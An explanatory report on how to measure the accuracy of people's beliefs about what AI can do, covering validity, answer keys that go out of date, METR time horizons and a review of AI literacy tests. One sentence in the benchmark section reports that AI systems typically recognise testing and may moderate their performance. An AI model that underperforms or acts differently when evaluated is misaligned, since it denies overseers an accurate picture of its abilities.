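# Measuring how accurately people understand what AI can and cannot do

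## What does it mean to understand what AI can and cannot do, and what makes a measure of it valid?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which used to need a human mind, such as writing text, recognising faces or finding errors in a program. Most people who choose a chatbot for their own letters, buy AI software for a hospital or draft a law on AI cannot test the systems thoroughly first, so they act on their capability beliefs, which are what they think a given AI system can or cannot do and how reliably. Since about 2020, researchers in education, psychology and computing have built questionnaires and tests of AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a person needs to use and judge AI. A person can score high on one of these and still have inaccurate capability beliefs, which is much of why those beliefs are difficult to measure.

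Mistaken beliefs about AI cause different harms depending on who holds them. A tenant who believes a chatbot is reliable on local housing law may miss an appeal deadline because the chatbot gave the wrong date. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) warns that widespread misconceptions can also misdirect regulation. For example, an official who wrongly believes that software can always tell AI-written essays from human ones might write a rule under which schools punish honest students. An expert who thinks a dangerous capability is ten years away when it is only two will advise a government to delay safeguards.

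### Five things people call understanding AI

People use the phrase "understanding AI" for at least five attributes. The first is knowing how AI works, for example that developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text, many billions of times, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the errors. The second is having accurate capability beliefs, which are beliefs about what AI can and cannot do. The third is skill at using AI, which shows in the quality of the resulting work. The fourth is feeling able to use AI, which psychologists call self-efficacy. The fifth is trust, a judgment that the system deserves to be depended on. Trust often leads to reliance, which means acting on the system's output, whether or not that is wise.

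Suppose Ruth teaches statistics and took a course in machine learning some years ago. She can explain correctly how a model is trained, but she wrongly infers that a system that learned by predicting text must fail at any proof it has not seen before. She therefore sees no point in trying a current chatbot on her students' hardest exercises, though it can solve nearly all of them. She also asks the same chatbot, with web search turned off, for the page numbers of quotations from out-of-print books, and copies them into a handout without noticing that several are made up. She understands the mechanism well, but she underestimates the chatbot on proofs and overestimates it on page numbers.

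Ruth's skill is also middling. She types one line, takes the first reply and gets dull lesson plans, yet she would rate her own ability with AI nine out of ten because of the course. She has little trust in this chatbot's mathematics and a lot in its references, when roughly the reverse would be warranted. She would rank near the top of her school on a quiz about training or on a self-rating, but near the bottom on a test of predicting which of thirty tasks the chatbot would get right.

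*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review covering 24 empirical publications, makes the same distinction. Verí writes that a person may know a lot about AI but rely on it poorly, while someone with little technical knowledge may check its output with discipline. Verí advises choosing the form of measurement to suit the claim. A claim about confidence needs a self-report scale (a questionnaire on which people rate their own knowledge, skill or habits). A claim about knowledge needs a performance test, with answers or results that an examiner can score. A claim that someone can do a job with AI needs a realistic scenario from that job.

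People also have more to understand about AI than they did in 2020, because many systems now work as agents, which take actions with software tools as well as answering questions. Verí lists mistakes that people make with agents, such as granting one more access than its task requires, or treating its report that it has finished as proof that it ran the required checks. The second mistake is a false capability belief, since the person thinks the agent's reports are more reliable than they are, and knowing how a neural network learns does little to prevent it.

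### Where AI literacy frameworks put capability beliefs

Most research on the subject starts from Long and Magerko's 2020 definition of AI literacy as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. To identify these competencies, Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, including research papers, textbooks, university syllabuses and opinion polls. They looked for what AI experts thought non-technical learners should know and what misconceptions those learners already had. They then listed 17 competencies under five questions.

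The list covers how AI works in much more detail than what it can do. Nine of the 17 competencies fall under "How does AI work?": how computers represent knowledge, how they make decisions, the steps of machine learning, the role of humans in it, data literacy, learning from data, reading data critically, physical action, and sensors. Four more fall under "What is AI?", such as telling which products use AI. "What can AI do?" has two, one of which is about imagining future applications. Only the other, the fifth competency, directly concerns beliefs about what AI can do. It involves identifying which kinds of problem AI is good at and which are harder for it, and using this to decide when to use AI and when to use human skills.

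The imbalance arose partly because Long and Magerko kept an idea for their list only if numerous sources supported it and, as they note, most existing research on AI education was about conveying how AI works. They were also writing for teachers and designers, and offered the framework as the start of a conversation. They still treat beliefs about AI's capabilities as important, pointing to polls in which people's trust in AI depended heavily on the task and arguing that accurate knowledge of what AI can do helps people decide when to trust it.

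The fifth competency is also the one that goes out of date fastest. In 2020, Long and Magerko illustrated it by saying that AI was good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, at repetitive tasks and at decisions in controlled environments, while humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, social interaction or the transfer of knowledge from one area to another. A test item based on that description would be a poor guide to today's systems, whereas an item on what a sensor is would need no change.

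A year later, *Conceptualizing AI literacy* (Ng, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 peer-reviewed articles and proposed four aspects of AI literacy, adapted from older ideas of literacy: know and understand AI, use and apply it, evaluate and create it, and deal with its ethical issues. None of the four is specifically about capability beliefs. A test developer could put them under "know and understand" or "evaluate", or leave them out and still cover all four aspects. An instrument can therefore follow either framework faithfully and contain almost nothing about what AI systems can do.

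### Validity as an argument for one use of a score

A construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. Here, the construct is the accuracy of a person's capability beliefs. Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with other professional bodies, rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" because a test can serve one purpose well and another badly.

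Suppose a hospital gives its nurses twenty questions on what an AI triage system can do, and allows those who score above 15 to act on the system's advice without a second opinion. The hospital is assuming that the questions cover the kinds of patient the nurses see, that the answer key is correct for the current version of the system, that scores don't depend much on irrelevant skills such as reading speed, and that high-scoring nurses accept good advice and reject bad advice more often than low-scoring nurses do. Strong evidence for one of these assumptions does not support the others. The last assumption would hardly matter if a nursing school used the same questions only to choose next week's lesson.

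Test developers usually gather four kinds of evidence for such an argument.

| Kind of evidence | What developers need to find out | In a test of capability beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the construct and little else | Specialists compare the tasks in the test with the tasks people really give the system |
| Internal structure | Whether answers go together in the way the theory predicts | Analysts check whether people who judge AI's writing accurately also judge its arithmetic accurately, or whether these are separate abilities |
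| Relation to other measures | Whether scores agree with measures of the same thing, and less with measures of other things | Scores should follow another test of capability beliefs more closely than they follow trust in AI |
| Outside criterion | Whether scores predict something that matters beyond the test | High scorers should make better choices about when to rely on the system |

A test that asks only about how AI is trained leaves out most of what beliefs about AI's capabilities cover. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call this construct underrepresentation. Tests about AI are also prone to construct-irrelevant variance, which means that scores depend partly on something the test isn't meant to measure. If sixteen of twenty yes-or-no items describe things a system can do, an enthusiast who answers "yes" to every item scores 80 per cent without knowing anything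 about that system in particular, and will score higher as systems improve.

Beliefs about what AI can do, unlike constructs such as anxiety or self-esteem, can be checked against facts, often by giving the system the task. It is therefore reasonable to hold a measure of these beliefs to a higher standard than most psychological scales. If its developers have never compared its scores with how well people judge or use a real system, that is a serious gap, even if its internal statistics are good.

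### Reliability, and three statistical tools

Reliability is how consistent scores are across items, occasions or raters. Tavakol and Dennick (2011) explain in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* that an instrument must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone doesn't make it valid. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too many is reliable but wrong. If people's answers about AI change between January and July, the test may be unreliable, or people may have noticed that the systems changed.

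Cronbach's alpha is the most widely used index of consistency across items. *We Can Do Better*, a primer on scale development, explains it using a six-item scale, which can be split into two halves of three items in ten ways. Alpha is in effect the average of the consistency estimates from all ten splits. It normally ranges from 0 to 1. Tavakol and Dennick note that reports differ on which values are acceptable, with figures from 0.70 to 0.95.

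Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations among all the items. If answers to ten items on ethics rise and fall together, and answers to ten items on programming do so separately, the analysis will suggest two factors. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes how scale developers use it first to find how many dimensions a set of items has and later to check that structure on new data.

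Item response theory models the chance that a person answers an item correctly. In a common version, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. People and items are measured on the same scale, so two versions of a test that share some items can give comparable scores. A negative slope means that abler people miss the item more often, which suggests a problem with the question or its answer key.

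### How a reliable scale can measure the wrong thing

A developer can't use any of these tools to find out what the items measure. Three items such as "I know what AI can do", "I am well informed about what AI can do" and "I could tell a friend what AI can do" will produce a high alpha, because anyone who agrees with one will agree with the rest. Ruth would agree with all three, but the items consistently measure her confidence. Tavakol and Dennick therefore treat an alpha above 0.90 as a possible sign of redundancy, meaning that the items may repeat the same question in different words.

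Alpha also rises with the number of items. For items on a common scale it equals k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r), where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, repeats an old calculation for a scale that mixes three unrelated dimensions, with items that correlate at 0.30 within each dimension. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen, although the scale is just as mixed. Someone who combined questions on AI ethics, AI history and AI capabilities could therefore reach a respectable alpha by writing more of them.

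Questionnaire items with no meaning can still do well on standard statistical checks. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes how the psychometrician Andrew Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with "gavagai", which means nothing. Answers from 400 participants gave an alpha of 0.91 and a clean two-factor structure, and the scores correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original questionnaire. Maul then used items written in the dummy Latin used as filler text, and after that items that had numbers but no text. Alpha was 0.96 both times.

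To find out why, Arias et al. repeated the gavagai questionnaire with 610 people and asked whether they had given the word a meaning; 81.3 per cent had. Those respondents answered consistently, using the meaning they had given it. In a second study, 548 people rated themselves on invented adjectives such as "cethonit". A single-factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, but a closer analysis found three unordered groups of respondents: people who kept to the middle of the scale, people who disagreed with everything, and people who answered more or less at random. Arias et al. criticise researchers who treat a good fit as sufficient evidence that a scale measures something, but they do not blame factor analysis itself.

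Many respondents may mean different things by "AI". Long and Magerko cite research in which many people took AI to be the same thing as robotics, and in which users often did not realise that they were dealing with AI. One person who agrees that "AI makes frequent mistakes" may have a household robot in mind, another a free chatbot from two years ago, and another the system their employer bought last month. Each may answer ten such items with perfect consistency, so alpha will be high even though they are judging different systems. Interviews can catch this problem early. Boateng and colleagues advise questionnaire developers to try draft questions on 5 to 15 people, over two or three rounds, and have them describe aloud how they arrive at each answer. More specific wording also helps. "Can this chatbot, without web search, add up a column of forty prices correctly at least nine times in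 ten?" leaves respondents much less room for their own interpretations, and an investigator can check the answer.

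## What counts as the right answer when AI systems keep changing?

The question about adding up forty prices names a chatbot, rules out web search and sets a success rate. It lacks only a date, so the correct answer may change the next time the company updates the chatbot. An answer key is the set of answers an instrument counts as correct, with the evidence for them. Nobody can write a key for "Can AI do X?" until the question specifies the system, the date, the tools and settings, and how often the system has to succeed.

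### Which system, and with what tools

Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces are all called AI. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Even if that claim is too strong, the variety of programs creates a problem for a test, because "AI can recognise a face" is true of one of these programs and false of the others.

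The right answer also depends on the product built around the model, including its tools and filters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has a filter that interrupts replies about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but because the company published the model's internal numbers, outside groups have made versions that answer. "DeepSeek-R1 refuses to discuss Tiananmen" is therefore true of the app but false of some other products built on the same model.

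Sometimes the question writer also has to specify whether the question is about the software alone or about people using it. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than a control group of physicians on diagnostic reasoning, but physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than the control group, a difference that could have been chance. In a later trial with the same cases, the clinician and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. Clinicians working this way scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for those using conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the workflow, since the model had not changed.

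### An answer that expired

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark, that is, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it, and its Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

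Suppose a test developer had written the item "The best AI systems can solve most of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4" in July 2025. The correct answer was "false" then, but fourteen months later it was "true". If the developer didn't update the key, respondents who had kept up with AI would be marked wrong, while those who had stopped following it in 2025 would be marked right. In item response theory, the item's slope would turn negative. A developer could treat a negative slope as a warning, but it would appear only after enough well-informed people had lost marks.

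Outdated answer keys also tend to be wrong in the same direction. Statements that AI cannot do something often become false, while statements that it can do something mostly stay true unless a company withdraws or restricts the product. Old tests therefore tend to give too much credit to people who underestimate AI, and averaging over many items will not cancel out the error.

### Time horizons, and why the success rate matters

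METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has the best-known measurements of how fast such answers go out of date. It expresses them as time horizons, meaning the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It uses estimates for the rest. It then has the AI system attempt each task six times, with software tools, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per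 cent. This length is based on how long the tasks take humans, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work alone. The systems are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, introduced the measure in March 2025 and estimated the 50 per cent horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's set with tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a news report on the extension, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's graph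 before the new tasks. At that rate, a task eight times as long as today's systems can handle comes within reach after three doublings, or twelve months. If a developer marks "no" as the correct answer for that task and then takes a year to write, pilot and publish the questionnaire, the answer could be wrong by the time it is published.

The same model has very different horizons at different success rates. METR put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success. For 80 per cent the figure was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, noted at the time. A logistic curve through those two points is

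p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/137)^0.81),

where t is the task's length in minutes and p is the chance of success. For a one-hour task it gives about 66 per cent. "GPT-5 can do software tasks that take a skilled person an hour" is therefore true if "can" means at least half the time, and false if it means four times in five.

At task lengths near its 50 per cent horizon, a model may consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The right answer for a particular task may therefore be a firm yes or a firm no, even when the right answer for the whole category is "half the time".

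METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The lack of this figure is a problem for anyone writing a test for nurses or tenants, because a tool that fails one time in five is of little use for drug doses or appeal deadlines.

### Can benchmarks supply the key?

Benchmarks are attractive to a test developer because someone else has already run the systems and published dated results. But most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. The best model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent, too close together to rank.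 A model that answers correctly can't score much higher, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A developer who based an answer key on MMLU results would carry those errors into it.

Time horizon estimates become imprecise when the test suite has too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to roughly eight or 20 hours. So the statement "Claude Opus 4.6 completes half of eight-hour software tasks" had no usable answer key, even though it named the model, the kind of task and the success rate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she pointed out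 that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and it requires someone with the right skills who is free for a month. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes another obstacle, which arose in a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. An earlier trial had found that early-2025 models slowed them down. The new data suggested a speed-up, but METR could no longer trust the method, because some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to make the work faster. The report adds that AI systems typically recognise when someone is testing them and may moderate their performance.

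Critics of METR's graph object more to what it measures than to its precision. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalise a single mistake and involve no other people. METR had itself rated its tasks for messiness, and no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin also doubts the figures for how long the tasks take humans, because there were only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people METR's staff knew, and METR paid participants by the hour. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired programmers. A test item about "what takes a human five hours" must therefore specify the kind of human, because a task that takes an outsider five hours might take an insider one.

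Figures from inside companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam converted scores on a general index of AI capabilities into time horizons rather than using METR's own measurements, and the conversion may account for some of the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoided conversions by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

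The graph's defenders mostly concede that the exact hours are uncertain but defend the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. METR says that its task lengths apply better to a new hire or freelancer than to someone who knows the project. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels.

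Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. The evidence that AI systems complete much longer software tasks than they did in early 2025 is very strong, and a test developer can safely base an item's correct answer on it. An item on whether a particular model can do a day's work in an office needs evidence from offices. The update by Kinniment and colleagues partly meets this need by including open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

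Questions about how much or how fast AI has improved need particular care because the answer can depend on the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth, in which models had five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

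The right answer can also depend on which system a person uses. METR tries different tool set-ups for a model and picks a suitable one before the scored runs. A respondent may know only a free chatbot with no tools and a short limit on its replies. If she says "AI" cannot repair a large program, she may be right about her chatbot but wrong about the system METR tested. METR also skips some releases and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

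### Questions that no benchmark can answer

Some common statements about AI have no answer key because they depend on philosophy or on what a word means. Lin sorts popular errors about language models into six misconceptions, each with some truth in it, and proposes replacing each with a question people can investigate. The last column below adapts those questions for a test.

| Popular claim | What is true in it | A question with a checkable answer |
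|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text | Does this product complete the task when it can use tools and see the results? |
| They produce the average of the internet | Training fits the patterns in a huge body of text | Do the answers stay bland when someone changes the prompt or the settings? |
| They just memorise their training data | They do reproduce some passages word for word | Does this output match a text in the training data? |
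| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The model stays fixed during use, but a product may store chats separately | Does this product use what I told it last week? |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters that a company can switch off | What changes after the extra training if the separate filters stay the same? |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Which of these tasks does the system complete, and how often? |

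The statement "A chatbot only predicts the next word" is close to correct as a description of one step in the model's operation, but it is misleading as a claim about what the whole product can do, because the product may search databases, run programs and use the results in its next step. Two respondents with identical knowledge can give opposite answers, depending on how much they read into "only". A poll question about how chatbots produce their answers can have the same problem. It is better to split the statement in two. The first part, "Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text", is true. The second, "A language model therefore cannot solve a problem it has never seen", is false, and it is the inference that led Ruth, the statistics teacher, to underestimate her chatbot on proofs.

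The word "understands" is harder to fix. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that humans have. Lin says current models have a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains and lack the human kind, but that the framework doesn't settle whether they genuinely understand. So a test developer who marks "AI understands language" as false in the answer key is scoring people on whether they share a philosophical position.

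Institutions make such statements too. Lin quotes policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that describe language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Someone could turn that claim into a true-or-false item and cite a respected source for the answer key, but the claim names no task that could be used to check it. Such items can be used to measure people's opinions, as long as they don't count toward an accuracy score.

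### Four ways to build a key

The most familiar method is to ask a panel of experts and set the correct answer to each item by majority vote. This works well for questions about how models learn and what technical terms mean, where specialists mostly agree and answers change slowly, but it works badly for questions about current capabilities. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that AI companies' recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Other specialists rate the same results as major advances. The correct answer to "AI now does original mathematics" would therefore depend on which experts the test developer invited. An item asking whether a given proof is correct would be better, because its answer doesn't depend on the panel.

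A test developer can instead take answer keys from published benchmarks. This costs little and is sometimes the only option for long specialist tasks, which few developers could afford to run. The item should name the benchmark, or at least describe its tasks closely. For example, a developer cannot use results from METR's suite as the key for "Can AI do a software engineer's job?"

For short everyday tasks, running the system on the test items gives the most direct evidence. Suppose people are asked whether Ruth's chatbot gives correct page numbers for quotations from out-of-print books. An investigator can find the right answer by testing the chatbot on fifty quotations with web search switched off and comparing its replies with the books. This requires no panel, and probably no benchmark covers the task. The investigator should decide beforehand what counts as correct and record the product,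 version, date and settings.

One run per item is too few, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot adds up the forty prices correctly in 18 of 20 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 70 to 97 per cent, so the investigator still can't say whether it succeeds "at least nine times in ten". Even 180 successes in 200 runs leave an interval of about 85 to 93 per cent. Dropping borderline items and keeping those on which the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails is more practical. METR can use six runs per task because it pools more than a hundred tasks to fit one curve. Six runs would be weak evidence for setting the answer key on a single task, because a system with a true success rate of 61 per cent would succeed in all six about one time in twenty.

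Running the test items on an AI system produces an answer key that is correct only for that moment. Adding a date and specific conditions to each question keeps the key correct. The answer to "In September 2026, could GPT-6 Astra solve at least nine in ten of the problems in FrontierMath's revised Tier 4?" will still be "yes" in 2030. By then, though, the question will mostly test whether people remember old news, and someone might answer it correctly without knowing what the chatbot on their phone can do. The extra conditions also make questions longer, so scores will partly reflect reading skill.

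Test developers therefore still need fresh evidence when a question's wording includes a date. A developer who wants to know what people believe about today's systems has to rerun the everyday tasks shortly before each round of testing, look up new results for the specialist ones, and update the answer key where the answers have changed. Comparing scores from before and after such a change requires statistically linking the two versions of the test. Publishing the old keys with their dates lets later researchers recognise respondents whose answers were right a year earlier, who have a different problem from people who never knew.

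## Do existing AI literacy questionnaires and tests measure what they claim to?

Most AI literacy instruments are self-report scales, so they have no answer key that could become outdated. Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, searched two research databases up to June 2024 and found 22 studies that had developed or rechecked 16 scales. Thirteen were self-report scales and three were performance tests.

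Lintner graded the scales with COSMIN, a set of criteria that medical researchers devised for health questionnaires. For most scales, a factor model fitted the data well and answers to different items were consistent with one another. A developer can check both with a single round of online answers. But few developers had asked both experts and members of the target population to judge the items, which COSMIN requires for content validity, the property it treats as most important. Few had given their scale to the same people twice to see whether scores were stable. None had tested whether a translated version worked like the original, or estimated measurement error, which is how much a person's score would vary if nothing about that person changed. Lintner did not grade the scales against an outside criterion, because no accepted standard for AI literacy existed.

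Since then, developers have added several tests with right and wrong answers, and one group has compared its test across countries. Verí's 2026 review starts from Lintner's and covers most of the newer instruments.

### Scales on which people rate themselves

The AI Literacy Scale (AILS) has 12 statements in four groups (awareness, usage, evaluation and ethics), which respondents rate from 1 to 7 for agreement. One evaluation statement, which appears in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, is about being able to judge what an AI product can and cannot do once one has used it for some time. This statement is closely related to beliefs about what AI can do, but agreeing with it shows only that people think they can judge a product. The total score also includes how strongly respondents agree that they always follow ethical principles when using AI, which is one of the ethics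 statements. Lintner still found AILS the best-supported scale for the general public, although the evidence for its content validity was very weak.

The Scale for the Assessment of Non-experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) is longer, with 31 statements on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Its content came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see one another's views between rounds. No members of the public checked whether the statements made sense to them. Lintner found that on 14 of the 31 statements, more than 15 per cent of respondents chose the lowest rating, so the scale does not distinguish well between people with low scores.

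The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) has 34 statements and also covers psychological matters, such as confidence in solving problems with AI. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) produced a ten-statement version in *Meta AI literacy scale*. They also stated the scale's intended purposes and derived testable claims from them, which is close to the kind of argument the *Standards* call for. On the question sheet, *MAILS* (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024), the "Understand AI" score is based on only one statement, for which respondents rate from 0 to 10 how well they can judge the benefits and drawbacks of using AI.

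### Tests with right and wrong answers

The test by Marie Hornberger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich dates from 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original had 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task, and 1,286 university students in Germany took it. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) reports its alpha as 0.82. Students who had taken an AI course, or who studied computer science or engineering, did better than students from non-technical fields, according to *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students* (Finney, Mehou and colleagues, 2026). A good test of AI knowledge should produce that difference, but a test that mostly rewarded technical vocabulary would produce it too.

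Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, cut the current 28-item version to ten items, which take under five minutes. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.91, but this figure is inflated because students answered the 28 items only once, and their answers to the ten shared items counted in both scores. The short form is less reliable, and its developers intend it for comparing groups.

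GLAT, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, covers systems that produce text, images or other media. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (*GLAT*, 2024) drew 25 concepts from 19 documents, wrote a four-option question for each, and dropped five questions after a pilot with 200 students. The remaining 20 had an alpha of 0.80 in a second sample of 355 students. A panel of specialists reviewed the questions, but the developers' figures for content validity come from the 200 pilot students, who rated how well the test covered the subject. Students who don't know the subject are poorly placed to notice what the test leaves out.

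GLAT has better evidence than most such measures that its scores relate to performance on a separate task. Jin and colleagues asked 83 students with healthcare backgrounds to interpret charts of how nurses had divided their time in a simulated ward. The students first worked alone, then repeated the task on new data with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the assisted task, after allowing for their unaided score, their skill at reading charts and their self-rated skill with ChatGPT. The result was barely significant (p = 0.04), and chart-reading skill had a stronger association with the assisted score (0.32). The study supports the claim that high scorers get more out of a fairly dependable chatbot. It is weak evidence that they notice when a chatbot is wrong, because the developers had given this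 one relevant background information to reduce its errors.

Finney and colleagues later gave GLAT to 6,746 first-year students at two American universities. Reliability (alpha) was 0.77, and two of the five discarded questions worked well enough that they may have been dropped only because of quirks in the pilot sample. Lintner found nobody reporting measurement error, but it can be roughly estimated from these results. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), which here is 4.04 × √0.23, or about 1.9 points. A student who scores 12 out of 20 could therefore easily have a true score anywhere from 8 to 16. GLAT is precise enough for comparing two large year groups, but not for deciding which students may skip a course.

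The average score was 59 per cent, which Finney and colleagues call low. But nobody has established what score on GLAT is enough for any purpose, and a test developer can raise or lower the average by choosing easier or harder questions. The students took the test at home, unsupervised and with nothing at stake, so some may not have tried.

The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) is largely a compilation. Markus and colleagues collected 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, translated them into German where necessary, added some of their own, and ended up with 51. They tested these on 514 German-speaking adults, most of them not students, and alpha was 0.83. Scores correlated at 0.58 with twelve questions from two earlier tests, but AICOS also drew on those tests, so a fairly high correlation was likely from the start.

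To check AICOS against an outside measure, Markus and colleagues wrote a five-question quiz based on university exams in computer science and data science. AICOS scores correlated with quiz scores at 0.42, just above the 0.40 minimum they had set. People with a computing background also scored higher on AICOS. Both results suggest that AICOS measures technical knowledge, but neither shows that high scorers rely on AI more sensibly.

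The same team has published AICOS-S, a 12-item form with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. According to Verí, its alpha is 0.71, and only the total score is dependable because the subscales are too short. The median adult gets 8 of the 12 questions right, and a score of 11 puts someone in roughly the top 15 per cent. The norms show how someone compares with other German-speaking adults, but not whether any of them know enough to do a particular job with AI.

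SAIL4ALL, the Scale of Artificial Intelligence Literacy for All, has 56 statements, which respondents mark true or false in one version and rate on a five-point scale in the other. Samples of 619 and 393 adults took the two versions, usually in under ten minutes. Its four subscales are named after questions in Long and Magerko's framework, and their scores are not meant to be added together. SAIL4ALL is the only test here with a separate score for this report's subject, a subscale called "What can AI do?" Lintner found good internal structure and consistency for the other three subscales, but poor results for this one in both versions.

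The subscale may have failed because its statements are badly written or its answer key is questionable. Lintner also saw signs of a ceiling effect, where too many people score at or near the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Another possible cause is that beliefs about what AI can do are not a single trait. People pick them up piecemeal from the products they use, so a translator may know exactly where AI translation fails but not whether AI can read an X-ray. Internal consistency would then be low even if every statement were clear and every answer in the key correct.

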